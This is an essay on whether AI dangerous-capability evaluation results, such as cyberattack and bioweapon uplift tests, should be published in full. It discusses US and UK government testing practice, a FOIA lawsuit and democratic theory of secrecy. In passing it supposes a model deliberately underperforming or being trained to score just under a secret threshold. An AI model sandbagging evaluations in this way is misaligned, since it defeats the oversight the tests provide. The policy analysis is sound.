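# The public accountability case for disclosing dangerous AI capability findings in full

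## What a dangerous capability finding contains, and what publishing it in full would mean

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. The best-known tests cover cyberattacks and making chemical or biological weapons. AI companies run them on their most advanced models, usually before release, and some governments run their own. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting such tests. It found little consistency in the detail companies publish, and many reports that leave out basic facts about method.

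Advocates of public accountability argue that whoever holds dangerous capability findings should publish them in full, because secrecy weakens democratic oversight, keeps researchers from checking the work and reduces public trust in regulators. The obvious objection is that true information about how to do harm can help someone do it. How far the two positions conflict depends on what a finding contains and what "in full" means.

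### What the tests measure

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm. The danger therefore depends on uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it, rather than on how impressive the skill is. Uplift varies by attacker. A model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't supply centrifuges, so it does little for a novice but might give some help to a state that already has a nuclear industry.

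What a finding shows also depends on which step the evaluators test. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people could complete the multistage work itself. Both results can be right, but someone who heard only about the first would overrate the danger.

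The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, tests cyber capabilities with "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden marker, and with longer exercises on simulated networks. One of these exercises, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a mock corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts in spring 2026, the first model to do so. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it a way in. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a harder test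 on a network with no deliberately planted way to break in. Both OpenAI models solved it with their cyber safeguards switched off.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes structured tests followed by analysis of the results. From here on, "finding" means the result of such a test together with the method, the evidence and the evaluators' judgement. A reader who wants to dispute the judgement "able to attack small, weakly defended systems" also needs the score of "three of ten" and the description of the network.

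### Who runs them, and what depends on the results

Companies do most of the testing of their own models. They also bring in outside evaluators, such as the research groups METR and Apollo Research, and give government institutes early access. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has tested advanced systems since November 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026.

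The company decides how much access outside evaluators get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators can often only query the model and read its answers, without seeing its internal workings, and that they tend to get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short, shallow access raises the chance of a false negative, in which evaluators miss a dangerous ability the model has.

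The results feed into large decisions. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the critical level but that the company's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI limited the most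 advanced cyber functions to a group of testers at first.

Anthropic has a comparable procedure. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company writes periodic Risk Reports that set out test results and explain whether the benefits of a model justify its risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. In both companies, a few people judge a danger to outsiders using evidence that they also control.

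### The four layers of a finding

A finding comes apart into four layers:

1. the rules applied and the decision taken;
2. the headline result;
3. the scores and the method;
4. operational detail, which means test material or model output that an attacker could use directly, such as a working exploit or a laboratory protocol.

In an invented case, a company finishes a model, Kestrel, and has it attempt 20 simulated attacks on computer networks. Kestrel completes seven. The company had decided beforehand that if a model completed five or more, only vetted security firms could use its cyber functions.

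Suppose the company publishes only its rule and its decision. People learn that the threshold is five and that only vetted firms will get Kestrel's cyber functions. This is already useful, because anyone can ask why the threshold is five rather than two, or whether vetting is a strong enough response. Readers can guess that Kestrel reached the threshold, but they can't be sure, because the company might instead have restricted the model out of general caution or to charge more for it.

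The headline result, that Kestrel exceeded the threshold, gives others a statement to which they can hold the company. OpenAI's August announcement disclosed about this much. It gave the wording of the critical level, the verdict and the steps that followed, but no scores. Readers of such an announcement have to take the verdict on trust and cannot tell a narrow result from an overwhelming one.

With the scores and the method, the reader learns that Kestrel completed seven of 20 attacks and can begin to argue about what that shows. Because 20 is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval, by the standard Wilson formula, is wide. It runs from about 18% to 57%, and underlying success rates in that range on attacks of this kind fit the result reasonably well. The threshold of five in 20, or 25%, lies inside the interval. Kestrel probably belongs above the threshold, but it could have scored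 below it on another 20 attacks of similar difficulty.

Publishing the scores matters most when the headline is reassuring. If Kestrel had scored four, the company would have truthfully announced that it fell below the threshold and released it without restriction. The interval would have run from about 8% to 42%. Readers who saw only the headline would not have known how close the model came to being restricted.

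The test method can affect the result as much as the arithmetic. If the company left Kestrel's safeguards on during the test, seven may understate what an attacker could do after getting round them. Seven may also be too low if the company gave the model little computing time. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the largest computing budget the institute tried. Evaluators may also leave some tests out of their reports. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI tests, includes a question about whether evaluators ran the same evaluation on earlier versions of a model and left the results out. McCaslin and colleagues list 28 things that a good report should contain. These include the scores that would rule a capability in or out, whether the evaluators chose those scores before running the test, how humans did on the same tasks, and any notable disagreement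 over what the results mean.

Operational detail in Kestrel's case would be the record of what the model did in its seven successful attacks, along with any flaws it exploited in real software. A specialist could use that record to confirm that the successes were genuine and not scoring errors, but an attacker could try to reuse it. In a similar case, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened and began reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers.

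The line between method and operational detail is not always clear. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada for an international network of testing bodies, warns that some test sets contain instructions for making weapons, and that a full account of how testers got round a model's safeguards would amount to a playbook for doing so. Such material counts as operational detail wherever it appears in a report. Careful editing can often preserve something useful. McCaslin and colleagues print a model example of a biology question with the pathogen and the laboratory steps blacked out. The reader can still see the form of the task, the approximate length of the missing passages, and that the question ranks at the 54th percentile of the test for difficulty.

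### Two readings of "in full"

Publishing a finding in full literally means publishing all four layers, including the exploit, which this section calls "complete publication". The more moderate reading, "publication except operational detail", means publishing everything about the rules, the decision, the headline, the scores and the method, and withholding only what an attacker could use directly.

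Public bodies already do something close to the moderate version. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performs significantly below the leading models, and it gives the scores. On 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. It completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, once in ten attempts. The two institutes print no exploit, but they explain that they had switched off the safeguards of the American models used for comparison, that the results are preliminary, and that the simulated network lacks defenders.

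Anthropic's policy looks similar but is less strict. Anthropic commits to minimizing redactions in its Risk Reports and to disclosing that each one exists. Its reasons for redacting include public safety, legal duties, personal privacy and the protection of intellectual property. Publishing everything except operational detail, strictly understood, would not allow redactions for commercial reasons. A company that withheld Kestrel's method because competitors might learn from it would fall short of even this moderate standard.

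Evaluators can have a legitimate reason to withhold test questions even when the questions would not help an attacker. Once questions are public, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, and the questions can lose their value as a test. The Canadian guidance therefore recommends keeping a large proportion of test questions private. Advocates of the moderate reading can accept this if evaluators describe the questions, show a sample and release the rest when they retire the test.

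A company can also disclose a finding only to regulators, legislators or vetted researchers. Kestrel's company could give all four layers, including the exploit, to a government office while the public learned only that the company had released a new model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a roughly similar arrangement at one company, which it gave half marks for sharing its results. The company aims to tell the authorities when a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated risk, but it chooses what to tell them and makes no commitment to publish evaluation reports. Restricted disclosure can give a competent reader more detail than publication would, but everyone else has to trust that the reader is competent and acts on what it sees.

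Testing rules need separate treatment from test results. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI models but did not release it. A testing rule exists before any particular model and applies to many models. Publishing it may help a developer train towards the test, but it reveals nothing about what a given model can do. A result concerns one model and may point to a weakness that still exists. A government could reasonably publish the rules and withhold the results for a time, though each is much less useful without the other. Nobody can judge Kestrel's seven, for example, without knowing that the threshold was five.

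### The argument in premises

The case for publication rests on five premises:

1. Officials and firms use findings to make decisions that affect the public.
2. The people affected have a right to the means of judging those decisions.
3. They cannot judge without the findings, and closed oversight does not replace them.
4. Those who hold findings withhold more than safety requires.
5. Publication does less harm than good.
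6. **Conclusion:** Therefore, those who hold findings should publish them in full.

Both readings depend on premises 1 and 2 in the same form. The Astra decisions make premise 1 hard to deny. Premise 2 is a moral claim that no test can settle. It is easier to accept when applied to officials, who act in the public's name, than to a private firm, although a hospital whose network someone attacks with Kestrel bears the risk either way.

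The readings differ from premise 3 onwards. An advocate of publishing everything except operational detail has to show that people cannot judge a decision without the rule, the headline, the scores and the method. The difference between seven and four is strong evidence for this. So is the conflict of interest that the researcher Peter Wildeford describes in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, an article arguing for more openness, where he says that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". An advocate of complete publication has to show that people also need the exploit to judge the decision. The best reason for thinking so is that scoring errors can go unnoticed unless someone checks the raw record. But an independent reviewer could read that record in private and publish a verdict on it, which is what McCaslin and colleagues recommend for sensitive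 details. An advocate of complete publication therefore has to reject closed oversight even for this narrow job, while an advocate of the moderate reading can accept it.

Premise 4, that companies and governments withhold more than safety requires, makes the argument a criticism of current practice. If they already withheld only what safety required, the argument for publishing everything except operational detail could still be sound, but nobody would need to change what they do. The argument for publishing everything needs a much stronger premise, that safety never requires withholding anything, even a working exploit. Evidence that companies or governments are too secretive in general would not establish that.

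The case for complete publication thus depends mostly on premise 5. On the moderate reading, publishing scores and methods has to do more good than the harm it might cause. On the literal reading, the same has to be true of publishing Kestrel's seven attack records, taken by themselves. Those records would help an attacker most, and they would give the public little that a trusted reviewer could not supply. CSIS, McCaslin and colleagues, and the Canadian guidance all favour disclosing methods, but none of them calls for publishing records like these.

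Complete publication does have one advantage over the moderate reading, because it doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as operational detail. If the holder of the finding makes that decision, the moderate reading depends on the judgement that premise 4 gives people reason to distrust.

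## How governments publish or withhold AI test results

In 2026 the United States government became much more secretive about its tests of AI models. In May its testing unit, CAISI, was still publishing results for models by name. By November the unit had stopped, and the White House was fighting a lawsuit over seven pages of testing rules. The British government, which tests many of the same models, continued to publish results.

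### CAISI's reports before June 2026

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025 and another, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. Days later it expanded its testing arrangements with AI companies. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, said these arrangements would help it scale up its work "in the public interest", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

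NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI could therefore test an American model, tell the company what it had found, and publish nothing.

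Both DeepSeek reports, and the assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI produced with UK AISI, concerned a rival country's products. A government has a motive to publicise weaknesses in a foreign competitor's model, but less reason to embarrass a domestic company whose cooperation it needs. The DeepSeek reports are therefore weak evidence that governments are generally open about test results.

### What Executive Order 14409 classifies

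President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order uses the word "classified" once, in Section 3(a), which directs several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process". This process will assess the cyber capabilities of AI models and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting other officials.

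Section 3(b) covers a voluntary framework for cooperation between the government and AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, which are organisations that get early access to a covered model so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order attaches confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements to the government's access, but it does not call the framework classified.

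The order therefore classifies a way of measuring cyber capabilities. The classification can reasonably be read to cover the threshold too, since officials set the threshold through that process. The order does not specify whether the result for a particular model is classified, and it allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It mentions neither CAISI nor tests for biological or chemical weapons.

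Suppose Kestrel, the invented model that completed seven of 20 simulated attacks, went through this process. The 20 attacks would be secret, and the threshold of five probably would be too. Officials would have to decide whether Kestrel's score of seven was also secret. Nothing in the order would classify the procedure by which the company submitted Kestrel and agreed on its first users.

Keeping the threshold secret already departs from the principle of publishing everything except operational detail. A threshold is part of the rules, and nobody can use it to break into a network. There may still be good reasons for hiding it, but they have to differ from the reasons for hiding an exploit.

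### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June, a week after the signing, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The instruction came amid worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which neither confirmed nor explained the pause.

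The order did not require officials to stop publishing the reports. They decided that separately, and the reported worry about Mythos only partly explains why. That worry is a reason for caution about findings on the most capable models, but a weaker reason to stop publishing reports on DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download and test.

The *Journal* described a pause during implementation. The order gave officials until 1 August to finish the benchmarking process and the framework, but three months after that date the unit still wasn't publishing.

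### A framework for companies only

The White House met its own deadline for the AI model evaluation framework. On 3 August an unnamed official told reporters that it was complete, and the next day staff reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called the document under review a current draft, so it is not quite certain that the framework was final that day. The White House plans to keep it private. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only companies in the process would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Axios also noted that the order does not require anyone to publish the framework.

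The administration did not disclose which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are, or who the trusted partners are. Much of the industry knew no more than the public, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Allied governments also could not tell whether they might qualify as trusted partners.

Reporters soon pieced together an outline of the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy later sued for the document, and its court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), collects what the reporters learned. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It leaves out open-source models. During a 30-day review, the company keeps the model in a high-security environment, restricts its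 own employees' access and logs any access it still allows. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

An outline like this gives outsiders enough to question the framework. They might reasonably ask why it leaves out open models, which an attacker can run without being monitored. But leaks do not provide a text that anyone can hold officials to. If the government treated two similar models differently, an outsider could not tell whether it had broken its own rule or whether the rule was vague enough to allow both decisions.

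The Commerce Department's export-control bureau had already issued a directive to Anthropic on 12 June that led, within ninety minutes, to the worldwide suspension of public access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Nobody had used that export-control authority on an AI model before. Access to Mythos 5 returned at first only for undisclosed trusted partners, and the bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June. This account comes from Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The order expressly denies creating a licensing requirement, but a company that had watched the June suspension might not feel free to decline.

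### The lawsuit over the framework

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, subject to listed exemptions. On 7 August Protect Democracy used it to ask four agencies for the text of the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it. It also requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the administration had set up to coordinate work on repairing software flaws.

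The nonprofit requested only the part of the rules that it believed to be unclassified. Its complaint stated that it did not want classified information and that its requests did not include the benchmarks or coverage thresholds. In Kestrel's case, if the nonprofit won completely, the public would learn how the government reviewed the model and who got it first, but not that the threshold was five.

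The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that Cairncross heads, replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order faster handling. It argued that because every new model goes through the framework, rules released after a normal lawsuit would describe decisions that nobody could still influence. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) also justifies the request by accusing the administration of having retaliated against AI companies that kept limits on how others could use their technology. Secret criteria would make such favouritism hard to detect, though the nonprofit did not show that it had affected any decision under the framework.

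On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. Despite an agreement that month, the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. ONCD's letter of 30 October, written on behalf of all four agencies, withheld all 30 records that they had found, 60 pages in total. A Vaughn index came with it. This is a list in which the government describes each withheld record, and its ground for withholding it, without revealing the contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) sets out the entries:

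| Records | Pages | Dates | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (internal and privileged communications) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying approved trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential commercial information) |

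The earliest message about trusted partners in the index is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving early users before they had finished the rules for doing so. The only record the government offered on its legal authority is a draft executive order, which it described as including discussion with government lawyers. The index contains nothing described as terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November.

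### Whether the framework is classified

Exemption 1 applies only to records that officials have properly classified. The official who announced the framework on 3 August spoke as though it were unclassified. "Just because things are unclassified", the official told Axios, did not mean that the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". That would be a strange answer to give about a classified document, but the official spoke anonymously and did not say outright that the framework was unclassified.

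The two positions are compatible if only part of the framework is classified. Protect Democracy itself described the document as referring to classified benchmarks and thresholds, so it may be a mostly unclassified text with a few classified passages. This is probably the most likely explanation, and it fits the executive order well.

It also makes the refusal harder to defend. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. In its original request letters, *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), Protect Democracy had asked the agencies to describe how much of any partly exempt document they could not disclose and how that material was spread through it. ONCD replied that it could not reasonably separate anything. For Exemption 1 alone to support that answer, each of the seven pages would have to contain classified material, and removing it would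 have to leave nothing intelligible.

The government can also rely on Exemptions 3 and 5. For Exemption 3, it cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. That law could plausibly cover material from a company, but it is less clear how it covers rules the government wrote itself. Exemption 5 protects communications within and between agencies, including advice to the president and deliberation before a decision. It would easily cover an early draft, but a finished framework that officials have gone over with Nvidia and Meta looks more like a decision than advice about one.

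Another, simpler possibility is that officials classified the document after 3 August. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, allows an agency to classify a record even after someone has requested it, if senior officials approve each document individually. Both statements would then have been true when officials made them. The government would still have to explain why a text it had already presented to a group of companies had become too dangerous for anyone else to read.

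### The case for withholding

The government has given its reasons only in outline. ONCD wrote that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", and that the trusted partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. Judging the government's position fairly requires filling in the detail, and there are substantial arguments for it.

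The case for withholding is strongest for the benchmarks. A useful test of whether a model can attack well-defended systems may contain attacks that work on such systems. If the NSA built its tests from flaws or techniques it knows from its own operations, a description of the tests could reveal what the agency can do. An adversary could also use a list of the tests to infer what the government doesn't test for.

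The American government has two reasons not to announce its threshold for dangerous capabilities before a test, though neither justifies keeping it secret forever. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, or hold back effort during the test. A foreign intelligence service would learn what level of ability the government considers alarming.

Trusted partners may have a powerful model weeks before the public does, so publishing a list of them would show thieves where to look. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about the government, warning that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The concern about naming partners fades once the model is on general release, because a thief can then get access by subscribing. It is therefore a better reason to delay publishing the names than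 to withhold them permanently.

The argument from company confidentiality is more practical. The government has no general power to make developers hand over their models, and the order expressly does not create one. A company whose customer list was published in the newspapers might not volunteer again, and officials and the public would then know less about its next model. Critics who want both a voluntary system and complete publication have to explain why companies would continue to take part.

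These arguments support keeping the tests secret, delaying the naming of partners and protecting commercial information. They give much weaker support for withholding the text of the framework. The government did not claim the exemption for commercial information over that document, and it would have struggled to, because it had gone through the document with competing companies together. Once the thresholds and any description of the tests are removed, the remaining text describes a procedure. An adversary would learn from it that a model undergoes a 30-day review in a secure environment, which Axios had already reported.

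### Objections from both parties

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June about the halt to CAISI's reports (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He agreed with the effort to secure critical systems and praised the NSA's expertise. He asked that CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and that the administration allow CAISI to publish its research "to the extent possible".

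Budd argues more from competition than from democratic rights. CAISI's findings help American researchers build on one another's work, he wrote, and its reports on DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The administration shares both aims, which makes his objection awkward for it. But CAISI could help businesses avoid those models by resuming its reports on Chinese models, without publishing anything about American ones. To help researchers, it would also have to publish findings on American models, because evaluators mostly want to understand the strongest models, and those are American.

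The broader objection came on 9 September, when the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called on the government to disclose the rules by which it reviewed AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories, who disagree about how much the government should regulate business in general, included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right.

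The coalition conceded that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework. It asked for the standards, requirements, structure and "operational details", by which it meant how the process works rather than anything an attacker could use. Its most concrete complaint was that a framework only the largest companies have read gives them a head start in meeting it and a chance to shape it, while smaller and open-source developers have to guess what it requires. The signatories added that Congress was writing its own AI legislation without having seen the administration's approach.

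National security concerns do not easily answer the complaint about competition. If the largest companies can read the framework safely, a smaller American developer presumably can too. The administration could remove the unfair advantage by showing the framework to more firms, but the public still couldn't read it. Critics who care mainly about accountability therefore need the coalition's other argument, that people outside the process must be able to see how the government uses its power.

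None of these critics asked for an exploit or for the NSA's test questions, and Protect Democracy did not even ask for the threshold. Their demands fall well within a policy of publishing everything except operational detail. The administration's refusal to release a single page therefore does little to settle the harder question of whether to publish a dangerous model's scores.

### Who CAISI's staff answer to

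By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent leader. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an AP story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Both spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the unit.

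Critics of the arrangement feared that the White House might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. The unit's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The Associated Press did not report that anyone had altered a finding, but the halt to publication makes the suspicion hard to confirm or rule out. When a unit publishes its scores and methods, outside experts can notice if a conclusion is milder than the evidence, and an honest White House can point to the report in its own defence. Without reports, critics and defenders can argue only from who oversees the unit.

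The Associated Press also compared AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. The comparison holds for a model's scores and much of the method, but not for the record of a successful cyberattack, which could help someone carry out another attack in a way that crash data does not help anyone cause a crash.

### What Britain publishes

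UK AISI publishes test results for leading American models by name, including Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's two Astra models, and describes the test conditions. Readers can use these reports to dispute the conclusions, which they cannot do with press coverage of the American framework.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead presents results in aggregate across the many systems it has tested. Aggregate figures show how quickly abilities are growing and don't expose any one company, but they are much less useful for judging a particular decision. If Kestrel's seven out of 20 appeared only as part of a trend, the public would learn that models were getting better at attacking networks, but could not use the trend to question whether Kestrel's company had been right to release the model.

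British openness is vulnerable because the most capable models come from American companies. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later *Politico* reported that ONCD had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays the story and adds that it was the second time that month Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. A senior American official told *Politico* that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

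If a model can find flaws in American hospitals' software, the American government will want the flaws fixed before more people learn of them, even people in an allied testing body. That is a sensible reason for going first, but it no longer applies once the repairs are done, and how strong it is depends on how long the wait lasts. A British tester can use a released model as any customer can, but usually with the safeguards on, so the test may miss abilities that appear only when they are off.

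British publication continued after the request, and the report on the Astra models came out on 1 December. UK AISI can decide to publish what it finds, but it needs companies' permission for early access, and the request shows that the American government is willing to ask them to wait.

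## Democratic oversight and the right to know what was found

The democratic case for publishing findings starts from self-government. Officials act on the public's behalf, so the public should be able to authorise what they do, correct it as it happens, and punish them at the next election if they do it badly. People cannot do this well without seeing the grounds for officials' actions.

Voters need different information to authorise, correct and punish official decisions. Suppose a government office reviews Kestrel, the invented model that completed seven of 20 simulated attacks, and lets the company offer the model's cyber functions to vetted security firms. To authorise decisions of this kind, voters need to know the office's rules in advance. If they want to stop this one, they need the test result while stopping it would still help. To punish a bad decision, they need a record of what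 the office knew, but a record published a year later may serve them almost as well. A right to the information needed to judge a decision therefore doesn't automatically include a right to see everything immediately.

In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska examines what might ground the right to know. On one common view, officials are the citizens' agents and owe them an account, so citizens don't have to suspect wrongdoing before they ask for information. On another, access to information is a human right, because people need information to make autonomous choices. But people disagree about how much they need, and in practice a legislature has to settle the disagreement through laws like FOIA, which also determine what can be withheld. Mokrosinska concludes that the grounds of the right to know also limit it. This is a good reply to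 anyone who thinks the right is unlimited, though it doesn't show that a legislature has set the limits correctly.

### Bentham and Kant on publicity

Jeremy Bentham defended publicity by its consequences. In *An Essay on Political Tactics* he urged legislatures to publish their debates, arguing that people with great power are greatly tempted to abuse it and behave better when others are watching. He made an exception for publicity that would help an enemy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that he also favoured secret ballots, because open voting could expose voters to pressure from private interests. Bentham's exception for helping an enemy would quite easily cover a working exploit, but withholding a capability score would need a separate argument.

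In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test that doesn't depend on counting consequences. Under this test, an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, "is incompatible with publicity". The test can show that a principle is wrong, but not that it is right. It also applies to the principle rather than to each act. For example, police can announce that they carry out surprise raids on the mafia, even though announcing the date of a raid would ruin it.

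An AI testing office would lose nothing by announcing that it withholds working exploits until someone has repaired the flaws. But if it announced that it withholds results that would embarrass companies whose cooperation it wants, people would take every silence as bad news, and withholding those results would no longer protect anyone.

Almost any secret passes the publicity test if officials describe the principle behind it vaguely enough. "We withhold whatever national security requires" is easy to announce because it commits nobody to anything. Conversely, some harmless principles fail when officials state them in detail. The philosopher David Luban suggested counting a principle's defeat by publicity against it only when people would defeat it for morally defensible reasons, a repair the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds sound. Voters who object to shielding a company have such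 a reason, but a developer who would train its model to score just under a published threshold does not, so a policy of keeping thresholds secret before models are tested can pass.

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, took nearly the opposite view from Kant. He thought secrecy could make an action right that would be wrong if done openly, and that people who believed this should keep the belief fairly quiet. Some officials may reason this way about findings, fearing, for instance, that people will panic over a model that helps novices write a virus protocol and overlook a trial in which novices did no better in the laboratory. The fear is understandable, but if officials hide this reasoning, nobody can correct them if they have misjudged the public.

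### Thompson's dilemma

Sissela Bok's *Secrets* (1982) puts the burden of justification on those who combine secrecy with power, but it also explains why governments need some secrecy. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) summarises Bok's three reasons: officials need to think a plan over before announcing it, keep the advantage of surprise, and protect confidences. All three apply to AI testing, where evaluators argue over preliminary scores, may not want a developer to know the questions in advance, and handle companies' private information.

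Dennis Thompson's article "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) describes a dilemma. Citizens in a democracy must be able to evaluate policies, but some policies they would want work only in secret, so "the act of evaluating defeats the policy". Chinen gives the example of the Americans who broke Japan's diplomatic codes before Pearl Harbor. Publishing the intercepts would have helped citizens judge the danger, but it would have cut off further information about how that danger was developing. Secret test questions raise a milder version of the problem. Publishing them would let readers judge whether they were hard enough, but it would also let developers train on them.

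Thompson's answer is that officials may keep the content of a secret if they admit that they are keeping a secret of that kind and give their reasons, so that people can debate whether they should. He called this "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". An official's own belief that the secret is necessary isn't enough. In Kestrel's case, the office could withhold the records of the seven successful attacks if it publicly stated that it withholds such records, why, for how long, and who checks them. A hospital association could then argue that the delay was too long, without having seen an exploit.

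In *Necessary but Illegitimate*, Mokrosinska (2022) doubts that this gives officials the authority they need. Thompson acknowledged that people may learn too little to give valid consent. Mokrosinska also objects that necessity has no stable threshold. If officials may override openness when a danger is great enough, they can treat each new danger as great enough, and no rule written in advance can define the exceptions. She thinks a community may look back on a necessary secret without regret, even though its necessity never gave officials the authority to keep it.

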